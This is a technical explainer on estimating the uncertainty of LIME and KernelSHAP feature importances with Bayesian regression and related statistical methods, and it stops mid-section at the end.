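# Estimating the uncertainty of black-box explanations with generative models of perturbed inputs

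## How local explanations are made from perturbed inputs

In machine learning, a black box is a predictive model that people query for outputs without using its inner workings, either because the owner keeps them secret or because they are hard to interpret. A local explanation accounts for one output of such a model. It gives each feature of the input (a word in a text, a region of an image, a column in a table) a number called the feature importance, which describes how much that feature raised or lowered the output.

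LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP are two of the most popular ways to estimate feature importances. Both randomly alter the input many times, record the black box's output for each altered version, and fit a simple model to those outputs. Because the alterations are random, the importances carry sampling error, and neither method in its original form reports how large it is. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to estimate this error with probabilistic models. Some also use probabilistic models to produce the altered inputs, and the term "generative model" is used both for these models and for those that estimate the error.

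### Perturb, query, fit

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

The program first represents the input as a row of switches, one per feature, all of them on. It then turns some switches off at random, which gives a perturbed input. What "off" means depends on the data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its many variants, describes the usual choices: deleting a word or replacing it with a placeholder, painting an image region in a reference colour, or replacing a table entry with a value from a suitable distribution. The program sends each perturbed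 input to the black box and stores the output, usually the probability of one class.

Each perturbed input requires one query. Ribeiro and his co-authors could explain a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) with 5,000 perturbed inputs in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a large image network took them around ten minutes. Users therefore have a reason to keep the number of perturbations low.

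The last step fits the surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near the one input of interest. Write $z$ for the switches of a perturbed input (1 for on, 0 for off), $f(z)$ for the black box's answer to it, and $\phi$ for the list of feature importances. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, LIME and KernelSHAP both look for the $\phi$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

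$$\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - \phi^{\top} z\bigr]^2$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of perturbed inputs drawn around the input $x$, and $\phi^{\top} z$ adds up the importances of the features that are on in $z$ (usually with a constant term). The term in brackets is the surrogate's error at $z$, and the proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much that error counts. This is weighted least squares, an ordinary regression with unequal weights.

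### Where the two methods differ

LIME gives a perturbed input $z$ less weight the farther it is from the original input $x$. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width that the user picks. This formula is only a sensible rule of thumb.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived KernelSHAP's weight from a requirement instead. They wanted the fitted coefficients to equal Shapley values. A Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, is the average amount by which a player raises a team's payoff on joining, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. In an explanation the $d$ features are the players, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the black box's output when it gets only the features in the set $S$, averaged over whatever fills in the rest:

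$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weight that makes a linear regression return these values is

$$\pi_x(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

with $|z|$ the number of features that are on. At all-on and all-off the formula gives an infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly at those two points. The importances then add up to the gap between the output for the full input and the output with every feature missing.

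With ten features, and a LIME width of $\sigma^2 = 5$ chosen for illustration, the weights come out as follows (only the ratios within a column matter, and $D^2$ is simply the number of features that are off):

| Features left on, of ten | LIME weight | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.1000 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0036 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.1000 |

An input with nine of its ten features missing gets little weight in LIME, but in KernelSHAP it gets the same weight as an input with one missing. In practice, KernelSHAP often applies this weight when sampling the inputs. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes a version that samples feature subsets in proportion to the weight and then weights them all equally in the fit.

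The choice of kernel can change the explanation even for a tiny black box. Suppose the box has two features and outputs 0.9 when both are on and 0.1 otherwise. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.4, and the two values add up to the rise of 0.8. LIME with $\sigma = 1$, fitted to all four on/off combinations in equal numbers, gives each feature about 0.58. A very narrow kernel would push that towards 0.8, and a very wide one towards 0.4. None of these numbers is a mistake, because switching off either feature alone lowers the output by 0.8, switching off both also lowers it by 0.8, and a linear surrogate cannot represent both facts. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) makes the same point about larger models, where the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

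### Another draw, other coefficients

The randomness in the explanation comes only from drawing the perturbed inputs, because the regression fitted to them has an exact solution. If we draw ten perturbed inputs for the earlier two-feature black box, with each combination equally likely, there is about a 6 per cent chance that none of them has both features off. The surrogate then passes exactly through the remaining three combinations, and LIME's importance for each feature rises from 0.58 to 0.8, whatever the weights, even though the black box and the input are unchanged.

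Real explanations have to rely on a sample of perturbed inputs, since twenty image regions already allow more than a million combinations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) attributes LIME's instability to this sampling. Every call to LIME generates new points from the same distribution, and new points can lead to a different surrogate.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one test case, using 1,000 perturbed inputs per run and reporting the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed from run to run. They argue that this instability comes partly from the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero and that LIME often uses to select features. A small change in the data can swap one borderline feature for another.

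Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, repeated LIME on scanned invoices, budgets and forms and compared how the runs ranked the image regions. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.432 when a standard algorithm called Quickshift divided the page into regions, 0.792 with another called SLIC, and 0.975 with a plain four-by-four grid. Using more perturbations raised the agreement, and images with more regions needed more perturbations. The grid's explanations are less detailed, though, because it divides the page into only sixteen large squares.

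These results are hard to reconcile with the original LIME paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the proximity weights. The weights do reduce the influence of the model's outputs for distant inputs, but heavy weighting also makes the fit depend on fewer points.

KernelSHAP's explanations also vary between runs, and this variation is somewhat better understood. Covert and Lee explained a single census income prediction 250 times and found that nearly all the error was variance (scatter between runs) rather than bias (a consistent error in one direction). They also show that, for a modified estimator that is easier to analyse, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many queries.

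The target value is the feature importance that the same explainer would give with unlimited perturbations from the same source. Estimates from finite samples scatter around it. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes the explanation computed from a finite sample from the expected explanation under the distribution behind the sample. It proves that the first converges to the second for a simplified LIME on continuous features. In the two-feature example, the target value for LIME with $\sigma = 1$ is 0.58, and 0.8 is an unlucky estimate of it. The target value depends on the explainer's settings, so even an exact estimate of it may not describe the black box accurately.

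### Prior, posterior and credible interval

Bayesian statistics is the usual way to describe this kind of uncertainty. Suppose someone moves to a new town and wonders how often the morning bus is late. Before her first ride, she treats every share of late buses from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. This distribution is her prior. Over the next ten mornings, the bus is late three times. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these observations to give a posterior, a new distribution over the share of late buses, which peaks at 30 per cent. A 95 per cent credible interval is a range that contains the share with probability 0.95 according to the posterior. Here it runs from about 11 to 61 per cent. If she instead counts thirty late buses in a hundred mornings, the interval narrows to roughly 22 to 40 per cent.

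A credible interval always depends on a model and a prior. The model here assumes that every morning has the same chance of delay, independent of other mornings. If delays cluster, say in snowy weeks, the interval will be too narrow, and she won't be able to tell from the calculation.

The same kind of interval can be computed for an explanation, with a feature importance replacing the share of late buses and the black box's outputs replacing the mornings. Slack and colleagues compute such intervals for LIME and illustrate them with COMPAS, a dataset that records the criminal history, jail and prison time, and demographic attributes of 6,172 defendants, and whether each was rearrested within two years of release. They explain the output for one defendant twice, with 100 perturbations and with 2,000. The two runs give contradictory importances, so a reader who saw only the smaller run could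 well name a different leading feature from one who saw only the larger.

At 100 perturbations, the intervals overlap, so it is unclear which feature matters most. At 2,000, they are narrow enough to separate the feature "Female" from the rest. The intervals reveal this difference in uncertainty; without them, the chart for 100 perturbations looks just as definite as the one for 2,000. This introductory figure covers only one defendant, so it cannot show how often LIME's ranking changes at 100 perturbations.

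### Two things called a generative model

A generative model, in the broad statistical sense, is a probability model that can generate artificial data. Each data point behind an explanation pairs a perturbed input with the black box's output for it, and people build probability models of either the inputs or the outputs.

An input generator is a distribution $p(z)$ that describes which inputs occur. Every perturbation method has one, however crude. Ribeiro and his co-authors randomly choose how many features to keep and then which ones, whereas Telnoff and colleagues in effect toss a fair coin for each image region. Neither procedure uses any data, so the perturbed inputs may resemble nothing the black box was built for. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) instead learns the input generator from the training data and draws perturbed inputs from a neighbourhood of the original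 that reflects how real inputs are distributed. Changing the input generator changes the mix of inputs in the fit, and therefore the target value.

A response model is a distribution $p(y \mid z)$ for the answer $y$ at a fixed perturbed input $z$, and it is the part that yields credible intervals. The "generative process" of Slack and colleagues is a response model. It treats each answer as a weighted sum of the features plus a random error, which tends to be larger at perturbed inputs farther from the original. It contains no distribution for $z$, so it can't be used to simulate new perturbed inputs. Calling such a model generative is standard usage, since most regression models work this way. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that modelers commonly model an outcome given its predictors without a generative model for the predictors, and calls such models not fully generative.

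The "random" error term represents the surrogate's failure to fit the black box, not noise in the black box itself, which typically returns the same answer every time it gets the same input. In the two-feature example, with unlimited perturbations, LIME's surrogate always predicts about 0.26 when one feature is on, while the black box returns 0.1. Treating such errors as independent noise is an assumption of the response model.

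The input model and the response model are separate, so a researcher can replace the coin tosses that generate perturbed inputs with a learned generator and keep the same response model, or add a response model to LIME and keep its coin tosses. The response model's equations return an interval for the black box's answers whether the inputs are realistic or absurd.

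## An interval for each feature importance

Slack and colleagues posted BayesLIME and BayesSHAP in 2020 and published a revised version in 2021. Both methods use the same Bayesian linear regression and differ only in the proximity weight, which BayesLIME takes from LIME and BayesSHAP takes from KernelSHAP. The regression adds a prior on the feature importances to the weighted sum with random error described earlier. Combining this prior with the black box's outputs gives a posterior for each importance.

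### From weights to error variances

The response model for the answer $y$ at a perturbed input $z$ is

$$y = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The answer equals the total importance of the features that are on, plus an error $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The variance $\sigma^2$ sets the overall size of the errors, and dividing it by the proximity weight allows larger errors at inputs with little weight. (Slack and colleagues also write $\sigma$ for the width of LIME's kernel, a different quantity.) With the LIME weights given earlier for ten features, the error variance is about $1.2\,\sigma^2$ when nine features are on and about $6\,\sigma^2$ when only one is.

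The response model takes LIME's weight at $z$, which expresses how much an error there matters to the user, and treats it as an assumption about how large that error is likely to be. This works because the log of the normal density contains the term $-\pi_x(z)\,\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2$, and summing that term over all the perturbed inputs gives LIME's weighted sum of squares multiplied by a constant.

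The assumption is at least plausible for LIME, since a linear surrogate often fits worse far from the input it was built around, but it looks odd for KernelSHAP. With ten features, the Shapley weights imply that an input with five features on has 70 times the error variance of an input with nine on, and that an input with one on has the same variance as an input with nine on. Lundberg and Lee's derivation of these weights does not involve the size of the surrogate's errors.

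### The two priors

The importances $\phi$ and the error variance $\sigma^2$ are both unknown, so each needs a prior:

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\ \sigma_0^2)$$

Under the prior on $\phi$, each importance is probably within roughly the typical error $\sigma$ of zero before any query. Slack and colleagues justify linking the prior to $\sigma^2$ by the intuition that someone who expects the surrogate to fit well should also be more confident about its coefficients.

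The prior on $\sigma^2$ is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. It has the same effect as $n_0$ earlier perturbations with an average squared error of $\sigma_0^2$. Slack and colleagues set both numbers to $10^{-6}$, so the new data almost entirely determine $\sigma^2$. Both priors are conjugate, meaning the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, so a few matrix formulas give the whole posterior.

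Slack and colleagues call this setting uninformative, which is fair for $\sigma^2$ but less so for $\phi$. The prior on $\phi$ has no parameter that could be set to $10^{-6}$ to weaken it. It affects the fit exactly as if we added one made-up perturbed input per feature, with weight 1, in which only that feature is on and the black box returns 0. These made-up inputs hardly matter among thousands of real inputs with weights near 1, but they matter a good deal if the real inputs are few or their weights are tiny.

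KernelSHAP's weights can be tiny. If we switch each of ten features on or off by a coin toss and apply the Shapley formula literally, the average weight is about 0.005, excluding the infinite weights at all-on and all-off. A hundred perturbed inputs together then have about half the weight of a single made-up input. Versions of KernelSHAP that use the weights for sampling and then fit every sampled input equally avoid this problem.

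### The posterior for one importance

Let $Z$ be the matrix whose $N$ rows are the perturbed inputs, $Y$ the list of answers, and $W$ a diagonal matrix of the proximity weights. The posterior depends on three quantities:

$$V_\phi = (Z^{\top} W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V_\phi Z^{\top} W Y$$

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[(Y - Z\hat\phi)^{\top} W (Y - Z\hat\phi) + \hat\phi^{\top}\hat\phi\right]$$

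Given $\sigma^2$, the posterior of $\phi$ is normal with mean $\hat\phi$ and covariance $\sigma^2 V_\phi$. The matrix $V_\phi$ depends only on the queried inputs and their weights. The black box's outputs affect the width of the interval only through $s^2$, which estimates $\sigma^2$ from the weighted squared errors at the queried inputs plus the squared errors at the made-up inputs.

Since $\sigma^2$ is itself uncertain, the last step averages over its posterior. Each importance then follows a Student's t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails when the data are few. With $n_0$ close to zero, it has $N$ degrees of freedom, and the 95 per cent credible interval for feature $i$ is

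$$\hat\phi_i \ \pm\ t_{N,\,0.975}\ \sqrt{s^2\,(V_\phi)_{ii}}$$

The multiplier $t_{N,\,0.975}$ is 2.78 for four perturbed inputs and 1.98 for a hundred. Slack and colleagues compute the interval by drawing many values from the posterior and derive the t distribution in an appendix. Neither method needs further queries to the black box. The posterior also gives a distribution for the error term, which helps in judging how well the surrogate fits.

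The centre of the interval is an old acquaintance. For a fixed $\sigma^2$, the log of the posterior density of $\phi$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - \phi^{\top} z\bigr)^2 + \phi^{\top}\phi\right]$$

LIME and KernelSHAP minimise the sum. The extra term $\phi^{\top}\phi$ is the penalty of ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero. Because $\sigma^2$ multiplies both terms, it does not affect which $\phi$ minimises the bracket. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so the posterior mean $\hat\phi$ is the ridge version of the LIME or KernelSHAP estimate.

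Slack and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with the same proximity function, the posterior mean is equivalent to the importances from LIME or KernelSHAP. This holds if the explainer includes the ridge penalty. Minimizing the weighted sum without the penalty gives the same formula without the identity matrix $I$. The two versions converge as the number of perturbations grows, but they can differ noticeably when the sample is small. The penalty also means that BayesSHAP's importances need not add up exactly to the change in output that KernelSHAP divides among the features, unless the program enforces the sum separately.

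Given the same perturbed inputs and penalty, LIME and BayesLIME produce the same feature importances, and BayesLIME adds only the interval. Slack and colleagues suggest that users who want a short explanation first select the top few features, as LIME does, and then fit the Bayesian regression to those. The interval then leaves out the uncertainty of that selection, which Zhou and colleagues identified as one source of LIME's instability. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, a study of linear regression when the linear model is wrong, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) warn that using the data to choose a model invalidates classical intervals. A credible interval with a weak prior is numerically close to a classical one, so it has the same problem.

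### BayLIME: a prior with content

The prior in BayesLIME is centred on zero and counts for little. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, started from nearly the same regression, independently of Slack and his co-authors, but wanted the prior to contribute. They let it have any mean $\mu_0$ and a precision $\lambda$ (precision is one divided by the variance), and write $\alpha$ for the precision of the error. For a single numerical feature with a constant weight $w$ and $n$ perturbed inputs, the posterior mean is approximately

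$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 \;+\; \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the ordinary estimate from the new queries. The formula averages the prior guess and the new estimate in proportion to the evidence behind each. If the prior suggests an importance of 0.5 on the strength of 20 data points, and the equivalent of 80 new ones gives 0.3, the posterior mean is 0.34. In this notation BayesLIME has $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\lambda/\alpha = 1$. Zhao and colleagues ran tests with $\lambda/\alpha$ at 20 and at 200, so their priors pulled far harder.

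BayLIME can run in three ways. Without prior knowledge, it sets $\mu_0$ to zero and fits $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ to the data. With partial knowledge, the user supplies $\mu_0$ and $\lambda$, and with full knowledge, the user supplies $\mu_0$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, from a different explanation method, or from a tool that inspects the model for faults.

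To measure consistency, Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times each and computed how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's rankings agreed poorly with fewer than about 200 perturbations. BayLIME without prior knowledge was indistinguishable from LIME, as the formulas imply, because the Bayesian method adds no information by itself. Informative priors raised the agreement, and stronger ones raised it further.

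I would read little into that last result if consistency were the only evidence, because a prior stays the same from run to run, so giving it more influence must eventually make the runs agree, whether or not the prior is right. In one of their settings, agreement was high when the explanations were based on very few queries to the black box, fell as queries were added, and then rose again.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of accuracy are more informative. They used image networks with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the network misclassify any image containing a certain mark. The mark is the true cause of the error, so a good explanation should highlight it. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a detection tool. They scored each method by the overlap between the highlighted area and the mark, from 0 to 1. On one attack, NeuralCleanse alone scored 0.000, LIME 0.385 and BayLIME 0.406. On another,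 the scores were 0.150, 0.599 and 0.637. BayLIME's gains over LIME are small, though it is striking that a prior with no overlap could help. In the example they show, NeuralCleanse had marked a spot very close to the right one.

Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make BayLIME "consistently and robustly bad". It would also make the posterior misleadingly narrow, because a confident prior raises the posterior precision, $\lambda + \alpha w n$, regardless of where $\mu_0$ lies. They leave the use of this posterior confidence to future work. BayLIME is therefore mainly a way to bring in outside evidence, while BayesLIME is meant to measure how uncertain the importances remain given the queries alone.

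### Two features, four queries

A black box with two on/off features illustrates what BayesLIME's intervals measure. Subtracting its output at (0,0) from all its outputs means the surrogate needs no constant term. The adjusted outputs are 0 at (0,0), 0.4 at (1,0), 0.2 at (0,1) and 0.8 at (1,1). No linear surrogate without a constant fits them all, because coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2 would give 0.6 at (1,1) instead of 0.8. Each perturbed input has weight 1, and the prior on $\sigma^2$ is negligible.

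With one query per input, the matrices are

$$Z^{\top}Z + I = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_\phi = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 \\ 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $V_\phi$ by $Z^{\top}Y$ gives importances of 0.325 and 0.225. The surrogate predicts 0, 0.325, 0.225 and 0.55, and its squared errors add up to 0.069. The prior's made-up inputs add another 0.156, so $s^2 = 0.225/4 = 0.056$. The half-width of each interval is $2.78 \times \sqrt{0.056 \times 0.375}$, or about 0.40. Both intervals include zero, so it is uncertain whether either feature raises the output.

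Now send each of the four inputs to the black box 100 times. It returns the same four numbers each time. The diagonal entries of $Z^{\top}Z + I$ become 201 and the others 100, and the calculation gives:

| | Each input queried once | Each input queried 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of feature 1 | 0.325 ± 0.40 | 0.464 ± 0.01 |
| Importance of feature 2 | 0.225 ± 0.40 | 0.266 ± 0.01 |
| Surrogate's output at (1,1), where the black box returns 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

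The importances changed because the ridge penalty acts like two made-up inputs, which have little effect when there are 400 real ones. Without the penalty, the importances would be 0.467 and 0.267 in both columns. The intervals shrank because the formula counts 400 observations instead of four. But four queries had already revealed everything about this black box. Those four outputs are enough to calculate the best-fitting coefficients exactly, with no interval, so the other 396 queries added no information. The bus passenger in the earlier example would be making the same mistake if she recorded each of her ten mornings ten times and claimed the precision of a hundred mornings.

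This comes from the error term, not the prior. Ordinary least squares has no prior, and its textbook confidence intervals also shrink, from ± 0.29 with four queries to ± 0.009 with 400. At (1,1) the surrogate's prediction is about 0.07 below the black box's output in all hundred repetitions, and the response model treats these as a hundred independent errors that happened to come out the same. Independent errors average out as they accumulate, so the formula narrows the coefficients' intervals, even though this misfit is systematic and does not average out.

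### Intervals for a function without noise

Statisticians faced this problem in computer simulations long before LIME. *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989) is about predicting the output of slow chemistry programs from a moderate number of runs. Sacks, Schiller and Welch wrote the output as a linear model plus a departure from it, much like the response model above. They pointed out that the departure is systematic because a simulation has no measurement error, although people had sometimes treated it as white noise.

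They instead treated the departure as an unknown smooth function with a Gaussian process prior, under which the departures at nearby inputs are similar. The prediction then exactly matches the output at every input already run, and the uncertainty grows from zero with distance from those inputs. In one of their examples, this method with nine well-chosen runs had an eighth to a tenth of the squared prediction error of least squares on a standard three-by-three grid.

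For the two-feature black box, such a model would have no uncertainty left after four queries, and repeating a query would change nothing. But someone has to choose how smooth the function is, which is hard to know in advance, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of runs. In an example from Koehler and Owen's *Computer Experiments* (1996), a fit that takes one minute would take more than nine days with 24 times as many runs.

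Koehler and Owen describe two ways to get an interval for a deterministic program, which has no randomness of its own. One is to put a prior on the function itself, as in the Gaussian process, and the other is to choose the inputs at random and treat the function as fixed. The response model of BayesLIME does neither explicitly. It puts a prior on the surrogate's coefficients and adds noise that the black box does not produce, so any justification for its intervals has to come from the random choice of perturbed inputs.

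Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, use the same response model and priors, and essentially the same posterior. They list the surrogate's approximation error and noise in the model's predictions as separate sources of uncertainty, but their response model has a single error term for both. Their theoretical analysis also assumes that the answers actually come from a linear rule plus independent normal noise.

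### When misfit behaves like sampling noise

The random choice of inputs is often a good justification. Buja and colleagues show why with a noiseless curve. They fit a straight line to five random points on the curve, then fit another line to five new ones. The two lines differ, although every point lies exactly on the curve. If the curve were a straight line, both fits would be identical. So the misfit and the random choice of inputs together make the coefficients vary, which is why LIME's explanations change from run to run.

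The earlier case of twenty image regions, with roughly one million combinations, fits this description well. A random sample of 1,000 perturbed inputs contains on average only about half a repeated pair, so almost every query reveals an output that nobody had seen. The surrogate's error at the next perturbed input is fixed in principle, but the person running the explainer cannot know it before the draw. The error therefore behaves like noise for her, and more draws make the coefficient estimates more precise.

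Slack and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial black boxes, one linear and one strongly curved. They ran LIME 1,000 times and BayesLIME once on each, with 25 and with 250 perturbations. LIME's results varied more on the curved surface and with fewer perturbations, and BayesLIME's credible region was widest on the curved surface with 25 perturbations. On real data, BayesLIME's 95 per cent intervals contained the target value in roughly 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

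Even the suspicious ± 0.01 in the two-feature example can sensibly be read as a measure of sampling variation. Suppose someone draws the 400 perturbed inputs by tossing a coin for each feature. Each of the four possible inputs then turns up about 100 times, but the exact counts vary, and the fitted coefficients vary with them. A large-sample formula that Buja and colleagues recommend puts the 95 per cent range of this variation at about ± 0.011, almost the same as the credible interval. The interval is therefore a good estimate of how much the importances would change with a fresh random sample of 400, but a poor measure of uncertainty about the black box, because there is nothing left to learn about it.

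The response model cannot separate these two questions because its formulas use only the inputs and answers, not how the inputs were chosen. For small problems, it makes more sense to query each combination of features once, weight it by its probability under the input generator, and calculate the coefficients exactly. Ten on/off features, for example, have 1,024 combinations, and 2,000 random perturbations would hit only about 86 per cent of them.

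For larger problems, the defence depends on independent random draws. It is weaker if the program chooses later inputs based on earlier answers, or if the perturbed inputs are correlated. It also depends on where the surrogate fails, because the response model lets the size of the errors vary only with the proximity weight. A real surrogate may fit well almost everywhere but fail badly when two particular features are off together. The intervals in the two-feature example were right partly by luck, because the best-fitting surrogate's errors are the same size, 0.067, at every input with a feature on.

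On real data, correcting standard errors (the typical scatter of a coefficient) for a model's misfit can change them substantially. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on income, vacancy, land use and other variables. The correction raised the standard error for the share of industrial property from 0.32 to 0.59, enough to make a seemingly clear effect doubtful, and lowered the one for median income from 0.19 to 0.11. They also show that, in theory, the gap between the usual and corrected standard errors can be arbitrarily large in either direction.

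The correction they use is the sandwich estimator. In the unweighted case it replaces the usual $s^2 (Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}$ with

$$(Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}\, Z^{\top} D\, Z\, (Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the squared errors at the individual inputs. A large error then widens the interval most for the coefficients that depend on that input, instead of disappearing into an overall average. An alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws pairs of inputs and answers from the existing sample and refits the surrogate. Both methods work for a deterministic black box with a non-linear response, given enough independent random draws, and neither needs another query. The sandwich estimator is less precise than the usual formula when the linear model is correct, and it is sensitive to outliers.

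## How well the surrogate fits, and how sure that is

A surrogate can fit the black box poorly even when the credible intervals around its feature importances are narrow. Suppose a black box with two on/off features returns 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise, and both are on in the input we want to explain. After 100 queries of each combination, with equal weights and no constant term as before, BayesLIME gives each feature an importance of 0.33 ± 0.09. For this input, the surrogate predicts 0.66 and the black box returns 0. Both intervals exclude zero, so a reader would conclude that each feature raises the output, although switching off either one raises it from 0 to 1. With a constant term, both importances would be about zero, which is no more helpful. More queries would narrow the intervals around 0.33 without improving the fit.

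A user therefore also needs to know how well the surrogate fits, and how far to trust that measurement.

### Fidelity scores

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The simplest score is the weighted average of the squared errors:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-\hat\phi^{\top}z]^2}{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)}$$

Another common score, R squared, compares this error with the variation in the black box's outputs:

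$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-\hat\phi^{\top}z]^2}{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-\bar f\,]^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the weighted average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does only as well as always predicting $\bar f$ scores 0. The surrogate in the opening example scores −0.33; it can score below 0 because it has no constant term.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score that compares changes in output instead of outputs. This score, "infidelity", is the average squared gap between the change the importances predict for a perturbation and the change in the black box's output, both measured from the input being explained. Infidelity can differ a lot from the average squared error. In the earlier two-feature example, where the black box returns 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, the best-fitting surrogate has an average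 squared error of 0.0033. If both features are on in the original input, its infidelity over the same four combinations is 0.01, three times as large, because the surrogate is off by 0.067 at the starting point.

Yeh and colleagues show that the choice of perturbations determines which explanation scores best. The gradient scores best under very small changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values score best when feature subsets are drawn with the Shapley weights. A fidelity score is therefore not a neutral way to compare methods that perturb inputs differently.

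A good average can also hide a bad fit at the original input. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, require the surrogate to match the black box exactly there, which LIME does not. In tests on 16 datasets, LIME sometimes had the lower average error for this reason, for example 0.190 against 0.224 on the Nomao dataset. The order reversed when they kept only the perturbed inputs that the surrogate gives the same output as the original, and measured how far the black box's outputs on those inputs were from its original output. They designed their method to do well on this second measure, so the reversal is not surprising, but it shows that a surrogate can lower its average error by missing the output it is supposed to explain.

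### Few perturbations flatter the surrogate

Explainers usually compute fidelity on the same perturbed inputs used to fit the surrogate. With few inputs, the coefficients can fit chance patterns in the sample. If a black box's output were unrelated to any of twenty image regions, a regression with a constant term fitted to 100 perturbed images would still have an R squared of about 0.20 on average. With 2,000 images, it would be 0.01.

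With only three perturbed images, a surrogate can fit perfectly even though almost nothing is known about the individual regions. Suppose each image keeps ten of the twenty regions, any two images share five, and the black box returns 0.9 for all three. Many sets of coefficients reproduce these outputs exactly, so least squares gives an error of zero.

Testing the surrogate on fresh perturbed inputs removes this bias but takes more queries, and the result still depends on which inputs are drawn. Koriche and colleagues calculate how many perturbations are needed to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true average error is at most 0.1 above the measured error, where a wrong class label counts as an error of 1. For explanations that use five of 100 features, they need about 2.9 million. The number is so large partly because the bound covers every possible five-feature explanation at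 once, including whichever one looks best in the sample. They call the bound conservative and used 5,000 perturbations in their main comparison.

Repeating the whole procedure is a more practical way to see the scatter. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted 500 surrogates to a toy black box for each neighbourhood size, each surrogate using 200 newly drawn points. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of the surrogates' accuracy and coefficients. As the neighbourhood grew, accuracy generally fell, its scatter rose slightly, and one coefficient changed sign.

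Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, fit a probability distribution to the fidelity scores from repeated runs, which gives a 95 per cent interval for fidelity. Their score depends only on the ranking of the features. To calculate it, they keep the top feature, then the top two and so on, and add up the squared differences between the resulting outputs and the original output. In tests on three regression datasets, the intervals widened when they made the explainer noisier, for instance by giving LIME only a tenth of the background data. This is a reasonable check that the intervals respond to noise, but each interval took 100 runs of the explainer.

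### The density at zero

Slack and colleagues get a measure of fit from a single run. They use the posterior of the error term $\varepsilon$ at an input with weight 1, averaging over $\sigma^2$ as they do for the importances. With $N$ perturbed inputs and a negligible prior on $\sigma^2$, this gives

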